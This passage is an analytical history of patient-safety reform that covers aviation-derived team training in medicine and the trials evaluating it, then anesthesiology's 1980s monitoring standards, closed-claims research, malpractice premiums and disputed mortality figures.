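Mechanical failures caused far fewer crashes after jets arrived in the 1950s. Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich (2000) write in *Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation* that it then became obvious that most accidents involved breakdowns in how crews coordinated, communicated and made decisions.

The deadliest crash happened on the island of Tenerife in March 1977, when the captain of a KLM jumbo jet began his takeoff while a Pan Am jumbo was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane was clear, and the captain said it was. The planes collided, killing 583 people. In December 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other crew members knew fuel was running low but did not warn him forcefully enough. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed,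 killing ten people.

In 1979 NASA held a workshop for the airlines on managing resources on the flight deck, including the rest of the crew, whose knowledge captains often failed to use. United began one of the first full courses in 1981. The training became mandatory in US civil aviation in 1998, according to *Error Reduction in Healthcare Through Team Training and Cultural Transformation* (2025).

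In aviation team training, captains learn to brief the crew before a flight on the plan and on what might go wrong, and to invite objections. In the air, crew members say aloud what they are doing and what they notice, so that everyone has the same understanding of the situation. They check each other's settings and calculations. A junior pilot who sees a problem must speak up, and do so more firmly if the captain does not respond.

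The training assumes that crews will still make errors, so it also teaches them to catch an error early or limit its effects. *On error management* (Helmreich, 2000) reports that observers on more than 3,500 flights recorded an average of two errors per flight. More than half were deliberate departures from procedure, such as running through a checklist from memory. Helmreich, a psychologist, had studied crews since the early 1980s with federal aviation money. He concluded from evaluations of the training that its effects fade unless crews repeat it, and that each organization has to adapt it to its own conditions.

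### Aviation as the model for the 1999 report

The Institute of Medicine committee used aviation as its main evidence that a dangerous industry can become much safer. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2 million in 1967–76 to 1 in 8 million by the 1990s. The committee attributed such progress to institutions that included a regulator, independent accident investigators, a confidential reporting system and a research program with steady funding. It modeled its proposed Center for Patient Safety on part of this arrangement. A single federal aviation safety program had about $60 million for fiscal 2000, nearly twice the initial budget the committee proposed for the center.

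Team training was a small part of the plan, but the Institute of Medicine committee called its methods "proven." Good evidence showed that the training changed pilots' attitudes and behavior in the cockpit. Its effect on accidents was harder to establish, because crashes are rare and aircraft and procedures were improving at the same time. Nielsen, Goldman and colleagues, who later ran a hospital trial of team training, acknowledged in *Effects of Teamwork Training on Adverse Outcomes and Process of Care* (2007) that its precise effect on safety was uncertain "even in aviation."

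### What pilots and doctors believed about themselves

Four months after the report came out, Sexton and colleagues published the first formal comparison of attitudes in medicine and aviation. Eric Thomas, who had led the review of patient charts in Colorado and Utah, was one of the three researchers. They adapted 23 questions from a survey that more than 30,000 airline crew members had answered over 15 years. They received replies from 851 operating room staff at hospitals in five countries and 182 intensive care staff at one American hospital.

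Sixty percent of the medical staff, including 70 percent of senior surgeons and 47 percent of senior anesthesiologists, agreed that they performed effectively at critical times even when tired, compared with 26 percent of pilots. Only 55 percent of the senior surgeons rejected the idea that junior staff should not question senior staff's decisions. Among pilots, 94 percent rejected it according to the body of the paper, and 97 percent according to the abstract.

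Intensive care staff rejected deference to seniors as often as pilots did, so attitudes were not uniform across medicine. Senior surgeons also had an unusually favorable view of their own teams. Sixty-four percent of them reported good teamwork with other senior surgeons, but only 10 percent of trainee anesthesiologists reported good teamwork with senior surgeons. In intensive care, 77 percent of doctors reported good teamwork with nurses, while 40 percent of nurses reported good teamwork with doctors. A hospital that asks only its senior doctors about teamwork is therefore likely to overestimate how good it is.

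The survey does not show that training produced the pilots' attitudes. Pilots who have taken the course also know which answers it favors. In the same issue of the *BMJ*, Helmreich wrote that most of the 30,000 pilots claimed to perform effectively when tired, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's 26 percent. The comparison with doctors left out pilots from Latin America and Asia, which may explain some of the difference between the two results for pilots.

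### Medical versions, and who received them

Anesthesiologists were the first to adapt the training, as part of their specialty's wider safety movement. *Interdisciplinary Team Training* credits David Gaba and colleagues with this work. Gaba, Steven Howard and others at Stanford University and the veterans' hospital in Palo Alto began teaching anesthesia crisis resource management around 1990. Anesthesiologists and residents worked in a realistic operating room with a computer-controlled mannequin that could stop breathing or go into cardiac arrest. They practiced calling for help early, dividing tasks and reconsidering their first diagnosis, then discussed a video of their performance.

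MedTeams, a project funded by the US Army, brought the method to emergency departments. In *The potential for improved teamwork to reduce medical errors*, Risser, Rice and colleagues reviewed more than 50 incidents and found nearly nine teamwork failures per incident. They also helped to develop a course for working doctors, nurses and technicians. *Simulation-based education for building clinical teams* describes the course, which began in a classroom and continued with half a day of simulated practice, during which instructors rated the participants' teamwork.

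TeamSTEPPS (Team Strategies and Tools to Enhance Performance and Patient Safety), which AHRQ and the Department of Defense released in 2006, reached further into medical schools. It covers leadership, communication, monitoring the situation and supporting colleagues. It also provides set phrases for difficult moments. Someone worried about a patient says first that they are concerned, then that they are uncomfortable, and finally that this is a safety issue. The materials are free, so a school does not need to write its own course.

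AONL's *AHRQ refreshes patient-safety training curriculum* (2023) reports that the third version of TeamSTEPPS merged editions for different care settings and offered sessions of various lengths for people short of time. AHRQ's *TeamSTEPPS Updates* lists a guide for people who train students before they qualify. MDedge reports that Duke University, where Jesica Santillan had received incompatible organs, was committed to teaching teamwork to all its medical and nursing students. The director of Duke's course for fourth-year medical students once stopped breathing in the university's emergency department after receiving a drug meant for the patient across the hall.

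Most studies involving students have looked at attitudes or simulated emergencies. *Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Teaching Methods in Learning Obstetric Emergencies Among Healthcare Students* (2026) describes an experiment in which two groups learned the theory of treating severe bleeding after childbirth, and one also practiced it in a simulation based on crew resource management. The group that practiced scored higher for overall teamwork, communication and awareness of the situation, but not for decision making. It is reasonable to expect some of this to carry over to a real ward, but the main studies of harm to patients tested training for working staff, not students, so they can't confirm it.

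*Enhancing Teamwork and Patient Safety Through TeamSTEPPS®* (2026), which advocates student courses, repeats the claim that poor teamwork and communication cause 75 percent of deaths in hospitals. That can't be right if reviewers judge only about 3 percent of hospital deaths preventable, as Rodwin and colleagues found.

### Emergency departments

*Error Reduction and Performance Improvement in the Emergency Department* (Morey, Simon and colleagues, 2002) evaluated MedTeams in nine hospitals. Some departments trained their staff, 684 people, and organized them into formal teams, while others carried on as before. The researchers took measurements before the training and four and eight months after it. In the trained departments, the clinical error rate fell from 30.9 to 4.4 percent, and observers rated teamwork significantly higher than in the comparison group. Robert Wears, who later co-wrote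 *Still Not Safe*, was one of the researchers.

A fall of 86 percent is extraordinary for a short course. Brown University Health explains that an error was any clinical task that "actually or potentially" put a patient at risk, as judged by a specially trained nurse or doctor who watched the case. This definition includes many harmless lapses and relies on the observer's judgment of what might have been dangerous. Observers also almost certainly noticed when a department had reorganized into teams, and they may have expected fewer mistakes. The departments were not assigned at random. The study is good evidence that staff worked together differently after training, but the size of the fall in errors is doubtful. The study also did not show that fewer patients came to harm.

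### A randomized trial in labor wards

Nielsen and colleagues randomly assigned seven American hospitals to team training in their labor wards and eight to continue as usual. Instructors from the seven hospitals attended a three-day session, then returned to teach a four-hour course to 1,307 staff. Each ward also set up core teams for routine care and an on-call team for emergencies. Lucian Leape sat on the trial's oversight committee.

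The main measure was the share of deliveries with at least one of ten adverse outcomes, ranging from a severe tear to the death of the mother or baby. After training, the adjusted rate was 8.3 percent in the trained hospitals and 7.2 percent in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two most common outcomes, severe tears and babies' unplanned admission to intensive care, varied widely between hospitals. Without them, the rates were 2.3 and 2.2 percent.

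The trial was much less informative than its 28,536 deliveries suggest. Women in the same hospital share staff and procedures, so their outcomes tend to be alike, and another thousand deliveries there add less than a thousand deliveries elsewhere would. The researchers allowed for this with a standard formula:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ICC

Here n is the average number of deliveries per hospital, and the intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how similar outcomes are within a hospital. During the five months after training, n was about 1,390 and the ICC was 0.015, which gives a design effect of about 22. The 20,863 deliveries in those months therefore provided about as much information as 950 independent ones.

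As a result, the confidence interval for the difference between the groups ran from −5.6 to 3.2 percentage points, so the trial could not rule out a large benefit or considerable harm. The researchers calculated that a future trial would need 11 to 13 hospitals in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a 40 percent reduction. Detecting a smaller, more plausible reduction would require many more hospitals.

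One of 11 measures of speed improved. Trained hospitals took an average of 21.2 minutes from deciding on an immediate cesarean to the first incision, compared with 33.3 minutes in the other hospitals. Twelve minutes could matter a great deal to a baby short of oxygen, and the new emergency teams could plausibly explain the difference. But if the training had no effect and the 11 measures were independent, there would still be a 43 percent chance of at least one statistically significant result.

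Several of the researchers had a financial interest in selling team training, which makes their report of a disappointing result more credible. They suggested that four hours of teaching and a few months of practice had been too little. They had found that adverse outcomes could take 9 to 12 months to fall at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which had tested the course but was not part of the comparison. According to AHRQ PSNet, the Boston program was associated with fewer and less severe adverse events and with fewer malpractice claims. These results are encouraging, but they come from one enthusiastic hospital and are much weaker evidence than a randomized comparison of 15.

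### Deaths after surgery in veterans' hospitals

The most favorable large study came from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010), Neily, Mills and colleagues analyzed 182,409 operations at 108 hospitals between 2006 and 2008. Seventy-four of the hospitals had received team training, and 34 had not yet received it.

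This program was far more intensive than the one in the labor wards. Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anesthesiologists, nurses and technicians could train together. Coaches telephoned four times over the next year. The hospitals also had to introduce briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards, guided by checklists.

Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18 percent in the trained hospitals and 7 percent in the untrained ones. After matching similar hospitals, the researchers estimated that the decline was about 50 percent greater with training. This figure compares the declines in the two groups and does not mean that training halved deaths, although *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* (2022), a review of surgical teams, reports a fall of almost 50 percent in the trained hospitals. Each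 additional three months in the program was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations.

The trained hospitals started with a higher death rate, which fell from 17 deaths per 1,000 operations to 14, while the rate in the untrained hospitals fell from 15 to 14. A group with an unusually bad year often improves the next year without any help. The matching reduces this problem but can't remove it, especially since regional directors chose their training dates partly according to how ready each hospital was. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that, without matching, a gap as large as the one between 18 and 7 percent would appear by chance about one time in seven.

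Another problem is that the untrained hospitals' figures compared 2006 with 2007, while 32 of the trained hospitals received their training in 2008. If surgery became safer everywhere that year, the improvement at these hospitals would have looked like an effect of the training.

The program probably did some good. Surgical teams told Neily and colleagues that during briefings they had identified patients who were taking blood thinners or still needed a heart examination. Catching such problems could plausibly prevent deaths, but a checklist might have caught them even if nobody had learned to challenge a surgeon. The study can't separate the effects of the briefings and checklists from those of the teamwork training.

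### Why the results differ

| Study | Comparison | Training | Other changes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morey and colleagues | Untrained departments, not randomized | Classroom course and practice | Formal care teams | Observed errors fell from 30.9% to 4.4% |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Eight randomized hospitals | Four-hour course | Core and emergency teams | No detectable effect on adverse outcomes |
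| Neily and colleagues | 34 hospitals awaiting training | One day, then a year of coaching | Briefings and checklists | Deaths fell 18%, against 7% without training |

Much of the disagreement between trials comes from the outcomes they measure. Training is meant to change how team members talk and share tasks, so those changes should appear first and be easiest to detect. Harm to patients also depends on their illnesses, the surgeon's skill and luck. *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments* (2026), a systematic review, found reliable improvements in learning and behavior. One of the reviewed studies reported that trauma teams completed resuscitation 16 percent faster, but none directly measured deaths or complications.

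An improvement after training can also look like a success until it is compared with results from hospitals without training. In the labor ward trial, adverse outcomes fell by 10 percent in the trained hospitals but by 21 percent in the others. In a randomized trial by Duclos and colleagues, covered by the 2022 review of surgical teams, deaths also fell in both groups. The difference between the groups was not significant, though the confidence interval was again very wide.

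The amount of training probably matters too. The veterans' hospitals had a year of coaching, and their results improved with time in the program. In another study from that review, Forse and colleagues found that the surgical death rate fell from 2.7 to 1 percent within nine months of training, then rose to 1.5 percent a year later. The rise would fit Helmreich's warning that the effects fade, but it could be chance, and the study had no separate control group.

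A more recent evaluation covered all of New Zealand. *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* (2025) describes the program, NetworkZ, which gives staff half a day of training with three simulated emergencies in their own workplace. Evaluators introduced it to one group of health districts each year, using the districts still waiting as a comparison, and followed 436,785 surgical cases. After the training, patients spent an average of 0.12 more days, or about three hours, alive and out of the hospital in the 90 days after surgery. The evaluators could not separate the effect of the training from other changes over time, including the COVID-19 pandemic.

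Staff in New Zealand rated their teamwork 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale after the program, but observers saw no important change. This is a good reason to distrust studies that rely on participants' ratings of their own teams. Training can also do harm if it is poor or distracts people from something more useful. *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (2025) reports that training for labor wards has usually been effective, but that outcomes worsened after it in some cases.

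Together, these studies support practicing emergencies as a team and holding briefings before operations. They give little reason to think that one short course will reduce deaths.

### Cockpits and operating rooms

Medical teams and airline crews have a lot in common, though some doctors would regard the weak results as a sign that medicine borrowed the wrong model. Both work with complicated equipment under time pressure, and both have a leader whom juniors may be afraid to correct. An airliner can crash when the captain makes a mistake and the crew says nothing. Helmreich describes a similar failure in surgery, in which an eight-year-old boy died during an ear operation. Nurses had seen the anesthesiologist nodding in his chair but said nothing because they "were afraid of a confrontation." The surgeon carried on even after the anesthesiologist failed to respond to the boy's rapid breathing.

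The same case also involved problems that a course in speaking up would not fix. Someone had already reported the anesthesiologist's behavior, and the hospital had failed to act. The hospital had also changed its brand of monitor the day before, so the boy's temperature probe did not fit.

Patients are less predictable than aircraft, as Helmreich acknowledged, and an operation brings together several professions with separate training. Most medical care isn't an emergency, and one letter in the *BMJ* debate *Have we gone too far in translating ideas from aviation* points out that good teamwork in health care extends well beyond crises. A patient with cancer may depend for months on people who are never in the same room, and a briefing before surgery will not ensure that a test result reaches the right doctor.

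Clinical teams also change constantly. Researchers at the University of Toronto found that for most procedures, the average surgeon and anesthesiologist worked together three times a year or less. Each additional operation by the same pair was associated with a 3 to 8 percent lower likelihood of a severe complication. Scheduling the same people together more often may be another remedy, though pairs who often work together may also differ in other ways. This turnover weakens the analogy with aviation less than one might expect, because airline pilots also often fly with someone they have just met. They manage because both pilots have learned the same roles and procedures.

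Defenders of the comparison with aviation disagree about how much of its method hospitals can copy. In *Safety in Healthcare*, Fuzier, Izard and colleagues (2023), a group that includes an Air France captain, think that surgical teams can readily adopt several cockpit tools, including checklists and the readback, in which a person repeats an instruction aloud to confirm it. Helmreich rejected the "mindless import of existing programmes" and wanted each hospital to study its own problems first. His position is easier to defend because it requires only that aviation provide methods worth testing. In an editorial, Catchpole (2013) called the aviation model a "double-edged sword" but also credited it with helping clinicians understand why errors happen.

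Hospitals have rarely made team training mandatory. Flight crews worldwide must take it, and airlines repeat it throughout a pilot's career. New Zealand's program reached only 41 percent of the operating room staff it was meant for, even with government money and national backing.

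## Anesthesiology as a case of change before 1999

American anesthesiologists came closer to requiring a safety measure than hospitals have come to requiring team training. In the 1980s they agreed on rules for how closely to monitor unconscious patients. Within a few years, a doctor who ignored the rules risked losing a lawsuit and paying more for insurance. These changes came more than a decade before *To Err Is Human*, and the Institute of Medicine committee later called the specialty's gains "very impressive." Since anesthesiology reformed without a national report, the rest of medicine might not have needed one either.

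### Early research on causes

Doctors had mostly blamed accidents under anesthesia on a lack of vigilance. Jeffrey Cooper, a biomedical engineer in Boston, set out to learn how they happened. In *Preventable anesthesia mishaps*, Cooper, Newbower and Long (1978) adapted critical incident analysis, a method from aviation. They held 47 interviews with staff and resident anesthesiologists at one teaching hospital, asking about preventable errors and equipment failures that had harmed or could have harmed a patient. The interviews yielded 359 incidents, including near misses.

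Human error figured in 82 percent of the incidents and outright equipment failure in only 14 percent. Breathing hoses came apart, or someone changed a gas flow by accident or picked up the wrong syringe. But badly designed equipment, inexperience, haste, distraction and poor communication had contributed to many of the human errors. At least a third of the incidents involved other mental errors by people who were paying full attention, according to the APSF Newsletter's *Accident Analysis Points Way to Greater Safety*.

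The study showed what went wrong and why, which the New York record reviewers could seldom tell from a chart. Because it relied on memory and covered only one hospital, it could not measure how often things went wrong.

### The broadcast and the insurance bills

On 22 April 1982, the ABC television program *20/20* broadcast "The Deep Sleep: 6,000 Will Die or Suffer Brain Damage." Pierce describes some of its scenes in *Looking Back* (2007). One patient was in a coma because an anesthesiologist had turned off the oxygen instead of the nitrous oxide at the end of an operation. At a New York hospital, two people covered anesthesia in five operating rooms, and the presenter was told that "they run quickly and pray a lot" when he asked how they managed.

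Ellison Pierce, who headed anesthesia at one of Harvard's hospitals, was then first vice president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA). He called the program a watershed and responded by setting up the society's first committee on patient safety. The broadcast's figure was plausible by the standards of the time. Pierce (1986), in *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology*, put deaths from anesthesia at 2,000 to 5,000 a year and thought perhaps as many patients survived with severe injuries.

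Anesthesiologists also had money at stake. Malpractice suits had multiplied since the mid-1970s, and a patient whose brain goes without oxygen for a few minutes can need care for life. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) reports that anesthesiologists made up 3 percent of the faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for more than 12 percent of malpractice payments. National figures were similar. A California insurer quoted in the APSF Newsletter's *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums* said anesthesiologists knew they had to help control losses "if they were to remain an insurable specialty."

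### A foundation and a study of claims

In 1984, the year Pierce was ASA president, he, Cooper and Richard Kitz hosted a symposium in Boston on preventable deaths and injuries. About 50 anesthesiologists from five countries attended and argued loudly, especially about monitoring equipment. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) grew out of this meeting in 1985. Its founders considered attaching it to a body such as the World Health Organization, but feared that international disputes would stop the foundation from doing anything.

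The foundation could not require anyone to do anything. In *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care*, Gaba (2000) thinks its independence was useful because it could bring together groups that disagreed about money and politics. For example, the president of a New Jersey malpractice insurer sat on its board. The foundation mailed a quarterly newsletter to every anesthesiologist and nurse anesthetist in the country, and over 13 years it spent about $1.5 million on research grants that led to 159 publications. Gaba, who was the foundation's secretary, considered the researchers it supported more important than their findings, since they could now make a career of studying safety. The American Medical Association openly modeled its own foundation, created in 1996, on this one.

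The closed claims project, which Pierce also started, began when a lawyer told Richard Solazzi, a resident in Seattle, that insurance companies' files must contain a great deal about anesthetic accidents. Solazzi and a professor, Richard Ward, reviewed ten years of cases from Washington State, and their results persuaded the ASA to pay for a national survey (Ward, 1986, *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data*).

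A claim is closed once the insurer has settled it, won it or lost it. The file usually contains the hospital and anesthesia records, statements from the staff, expert opinions and the amount paid. Practicing anesthesiologists visited the insurers, read the files and filled in a standard form that identified no one. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999) reports, for example, that the first 900 claims included 14 young, healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped under spinal anesthesia. A single hospital might never have seen two such cases. Six of the patients died and the others suffered permanent brain damage, although staff had managed every arrest appropriately by the standards of the time. The investigators suspected that the usual treatment did not get enough blood to the brain in these patients, and recommended giving epinephrine early.

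Claims are a poor basis for calculating risk. Many injured patients never sue, some uninjured ones do, and the insurers did not know how many anesthetics their doctors had given. Cheney, who directed the project, said it could generate hypotheses but not test them.

### The monitoring standards

At Harvard, change began with the hospitals' malpractice insurer, whose director of loss prevention, James Holzer, asked the chiefs of anesthesia to address the causes of the claims. In a letter, PSQH's *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership*, Cooper recalled that most insurers and doctors' groups at the time preferred to fight claims in court and lobby for limits on payments. The chiefs appointed a committee, which read the closed claims and decided that the most important common problem was a failure to monitor patients adequately.

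The Harvard department adopted its rules in March 1985 and published them in *JAMA* in August 1986. An anesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, which was not yet universal practice. Staff had to measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and continuously display the heart's electrical activity and monitor breathing and circulation. Machines needed an oxygen analyzer and an alarm for disconnected hoses.

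*Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) reports that the committee expected resistance but met none. One reason is that the committee had left out the most contentious item, a requirement to use pulse oximetry, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood. Some members wanted the requirement, but others thought influential older colleagues would refuse to accept it. Cooper wrote that the dispute almost split the committee.

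John Eichhorn, who chaired the Harvard committee, was also secretary of a new ASA committee on standards. In October 1986, the ASA's delegates easily passed national rules based largely on Harvard's. The rules "encouraged" but did not require oximetry and capnography (monitoring of exhaled carbon dioxide), because the devices were expensive and not yet available everywhere. The society made oximetry mandatory in 1989 and capnography later. It first established that it could set rules by requiring what most members already did, and then tightened them.

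| Body | Its power over anesthesiologists | How it used that power |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard's anesthesia department | Could set rules for its nine hospitals | Required minimum monitoring from 1985 |
| ASA | Could define good practice, but not take away a license | Adopted national standards in 1986 |
| Courts | Could hold a doctor liable for an injury | Could judge care against the ASA's standards |
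| Insurers | Could set premiums and conditions of cover | Gave discounts for monitoring; one in Louisiana made oximetry compulsory |
| APSF | None | Spread information and paid for research |

The ASA deliberately used the word "standards" instead of "guidelines." Eichhorn says a doctor who willfully departed from the standards and injured a patient would automatically lose in court. That may be too strong, since juries can be unpredictable, but few doctors would have wanted to take the risk, so the rules of a voluntary society had much of the force of a legal requirement.

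Oximetry and capnography were well suited to the accidents in the claims files. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. A capnograph measures the carbon dioxide in each exhaled breath. If a doctor puts a breathing tube into the esophagus instead of the windpipe, the capnograph reveals the mistake within one breath, because the stomach gives off very little carbon dioxide. The oximeter can take several minutes if the patient was breathing extra oxygen beforehand, because the body first uses up its reserve. But an oximeter can detect low oxygen from many other causes, such as mucus blocking the airways.

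Doctors traditionally checked the placement of a breathing tube by listening to both sides of the chest. Among the first 432 claims, Ward found 29 patients who had died or suffered brain damage because nobody noticed that the tube was in the esophagus. Doctors had done this check in 18 of those cases. In a subset of 156 claims, reviewers judged that the two monitors would have prevented 20 percent of the complications, and these accounted for $13 million of the $24 million paid. The reviewers knew how each case had ended, so they may have been too confident that someone would have noticed the alarm and responded in time.

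### How the savings worked

American insurers set a specialty's premium by multiplying the rate for the lowest-risk doctors by a risk factor, which was 5 for anesthesiologists in Massachusetts. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) describes an agreement that the state approved in 1987. Anesthesiologists who followed the ASA standards and used both monitors got a discount of 15 or 20 percent, depending on the type of policy. As claims fell, the insurer also cut the risk factor, to 4 in 1988, 3.5 in 1989 and 3 in 1990. With the 20 percent discount, a premium of $24,268 had fallen to about $13,800.

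Insurers in at least five other states offered discounts of 20 to 25 percent for similar commitments. Most of these offers came after the ASA adopted its standards, so they cannot explain why it adopted them. High premiums and the fear of losing coverage gave anesthesiologists a reason to act, and the discounts then rewarded those who complied and put pressure on the rest.

The equipment was cheap compared with the accidents. Pierce cited an estimate of about $7 per patient over the life of the instruments. *Anesthetic mishaps and the cost of monitoring* predicts that a full set of monitors would pay for itself in about eight months if it prevented half of all incidents, though the result depends heavily on that assumption. Hospitals usually bought the monitors while the anesthesiologists got the discount, so advocates had to persuade administrators too. A 1985 analysis aimed partly at administrators,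 summarized in APSF Newsletter's *Deaths During General Anesthesia*, put the insurance losses from preventable deaths at $100 million a year.

Eichhorn regards the fall in premiums as a form of proof that the standards worked, because actuaries do not lower premiums out of charity. Premiums for his Harvard colleagues fell by 66 percent between 1986 and 1991. But insurers were cutting rates for other doctors too, including a reduction of 20 to 25 percent planned for all Massachusetts physicians in 1991. The risk factor is a better measure because it compares anesthesiologists with other doctors. *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* (Pierce, 1989) reports that it fell from 5 to 3, or by 40 percent, at Harvard's insurer.

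Claims for injuries from lack of oxygen also fell sharply. Pierce reported that the main Massachusetts insurer had 27 major claims of this kind in the 18 months to the end of 1986 and none in 1988. Turpin gives an average of six to eight a year from 1975 to mid-1987, so Pierce may have chosen an unusually bad period or counted differently. A fall from six or eight to none is still impressive, but some patients injured in 1988 might not have sued yet. The most careful anesthesiologists may also have been the first to join the program. In Colorado, claims fell at an insurer that recommended safety guidelines but neither required them nor offered a discount. Pierce acknowledged that the causes of the improvement were "hotly debated" and that better training and better-qualified staff might also have contributed.

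### Safety in textbooks and residency

Anesthesiologists were writing about risk for their trainees before the ASA had any standards. *Complications in Anesthesiology*, a 1983 textbook, discussed how anesthesia contributes to deaths in surgery. In 1984 Pierce and Cooper edited a collection on anesthetic mishaps that included the Washington State claims. The 1986 edition of *Anesthesia*, a general textbook edited by Ronald Miller, had a chapter on risk. This early work may help explain why every anesthesia textbook that Kane and colleagues later counted covered patient safety.

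The ASA's safety committee made a series of teaching videotapes, with Pierce as executive producer. The society also planned to use the claims data to choose subjects for its courses. Pierce advised departments to discuss all critical incidents at their morbidity and mortality conferences, and to teach how equipment works and how it fails. Residents attend these conferences, so they would have heard about near misses as well as deaths. Educators still use the claims data. OpenAnesthesia's teaching page *ASA Closed Claims*, updated in April 2026, covers the project's findings on brain injuries.

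Residents probably learned more from the standards than from any course. Eichhorn points out that people who trained after the late 1980s have never known anesthesia without routine monitoring. They learned it by doing it on every patient, under teachers who had to do it too, so it needed no separate time in the curriculum. But a resident could learn to attach an oximeter without learning why accidents happen.

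Simulation training spread more slowly. Gaba wrote in 2000 that only a tiny minority of anesthesiologists had access to advanced simulation and that nobody required it for certification. At Harvard, the anesthesia chiefs later asked the insurer to reward doctors who took the simulator-based crisis course. According to Cooper's letter, doctors who took part in simulation and some shorter activities paid 35 percent lower premiums than those who did not.

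Anesthesiology's progress on safety did not necessarily reach medical students. *Patient safety in undergraduate medical education* (Hoffmann, Kubitz and colleagues, 2019) describes how the anesthesiology department in Hamburg, Germany, added patient safety to its required teaching in 2013. No extra hours were available, so the department replaced a 60-minute lecture on airways with one on error, and an anesthesia case with one about surgery on the wrong leg. It also gave students three safety tasks to complete in the operating room. In a simulator, the 25 students observed after the change asked more safety questions before starting an anesthetic than 28 from the previous term. The groups were small, and the researchers did not test whether the difference was significant. Hamburg is one school in another country, but its experience suggests that a specialty can lead in safety for decades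 before it teaches the subject to students.

### The mortality claim

The Institute of Medicine committee wrote that anesthesia killed two patients per 10,000 anesthetics in the early 1980s and about one per 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s. That would be a 40- to 60-fold improvement in less than 20 years.

In *Anesthesia safety*, Lagasse (2002) found 23 published death rates for 1955 to 1992, only one of which was as low as the committee's later figure. That rate, one death in 200,200 anesthetics, matches Eichhorn's study of 1,001,000 patients at the Harvard hospitals and implies that five of them died. Eichhorn counted a death only if it happened in the operating room, the patient was healthy or had mild disease, anesthesia was the sole cause, and the insurer knew about the case. The study also included accidents from before the monitoring standards. If the committee relied on this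 study, as Lagasse suspected, much of the apparent improvement came from comparing different kinds of death.

Lagasse also analyzed 184,472 anesthetics given at two American hospital networks between 1992 and 1999. Fellow anesthesiologists reviewed all 347 deaths that occurred within two days of a procedure. The table shows how the mortality rate depends on which of these deaths one counts.

| Deaths counted | Number | Rate |
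|---|---|---|
| All deaths within two days | 347 | 1 in 532 |
| Error by anesthesia staff contributed | 14 | 1 in 13,177 |
| Error by anesthesia staff was a major contributor | 4 | 1 in 46,118 |
| Error contributed, and legal action followed | 3 | 1 in 61,490 |
| Same, among patients with mild disease or none | 1 | 1 in 126,711 |

Rates from the same hospitals can therefore differ almost tenfold, even if they count only deaths that involved an error. The committee's starting point was also uncertain. Pierce's 1986 article gives a range from one death in 10,000 to one in 4,000, and cites a hospital study by Keenan and Boyan that found 0.9 per 10,000. Lagasse's broad measure works out at 0.76 per 10,000, so comparing it with Keenan and Boyan's figure would suggest very little progress.

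That comparison is not reliable either. Keenan and Boyan looked only at cardiac arrests, while Lagasse's reviewers counted even minor contributions from error. Surgeons were also operating on older and sicker patients by the 1990s, so care could have become safer even if the death rate held steady. With only fourteen deaths, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 8,000 to one in 24,000. Lagasse showed that the committee had not established a 40-fold fall, though anesthesia may still have become safer.

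More recent figures have the same problems:

- In Australia, the official rate went from one death in 79,509 anesthetics in 1997–99 to one in 56,000 in 2000–02. Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management's *Safety in Anaesthesia* denies that anesthesia had become more dangerous, and gives estimates of avoidable deaths in rich countries that range from one in 10,000 to one in 200,000.
- A study of US death certificates found 2,211 deaths related to anesthesia between 1999 and 2005, according to the law firm Weitz & Luxenberg. That is about 316 a year, far below Pierce's 2,000 to 5,000, but certificates miss any case in which the doctor recorded only the patient's disease.
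- At a Japanese university hospital, 41 of 46,378 patients died within 48 hours of an anesthetic between 2008 and 2017. Sato, Ida and colleagues (2020), in *Perianesthetic death*, sorted them into deaths that anesthesia caused, deaths it contributed to and deaths unrelated to it.
- *Mortality and cardiac arrest rates of emergency surgery*, a review of studies from many countries, reports 227 deaths around the time of surgery per 10,000 anesthetics before 2000 and 46 since. These are deaths from all causes, so better surgery and intensive care could account for much of the fall.

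The claims files contain better evidence that monitoring helped. Death and brain damage made up 56 percent of claims in the 1970s but 31 percent in the early 1990s. That share could have fallen because more people sued over minor injuries, as Cheney acknowledged. But the mix of severe injuries changed too. Claims for inadequate ventilation fell, and claims for tubes placed in the esophagus fell to a lesser extent. The new monitors can detect both problems. Claims from difficult intubation, which monitors do little to prevent, stayed about the same. A general improvement in doctors' skill should have reduced all three.

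Gaba wrote that no study had been large enough to prove that the monitors improved patients' outcomes. At Lagasse's rate of one death in about 13,000 anesthetics, a randomized trial would need more than a million patients to have a good chance of detecting even a halving of deaths. Anesthesiologists adopted the monitors without that proof because the devices were inexpensive, offered a plausible way of preventing harm, and would probably have caught the problems in accidents already on record.

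### What medicine as a whole lacked

Anesthesiology shows that doctors can change their practice without a national report, but not that they can do so without a public shock, because the ABC broadcast did for one specialty some of what the 1999 report later did for hospitals. Both the broadcast and the report combined a large annual toll with the stories of particular patients, and neither met Birkland's strict definition of a focusing event.

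The broadcast's influence is hard to judge. By Pierce's account, it led directly to the ASA's safety committee. The Harvard standards arose separately from the insurer's losses, and Cooper does not mention television in his letter about them. Cooper's research and the rise in premiums both began before 1982. Harvard might well have written its standards without the broadcast, but it is less clear that a national society would have adopted them within two years.

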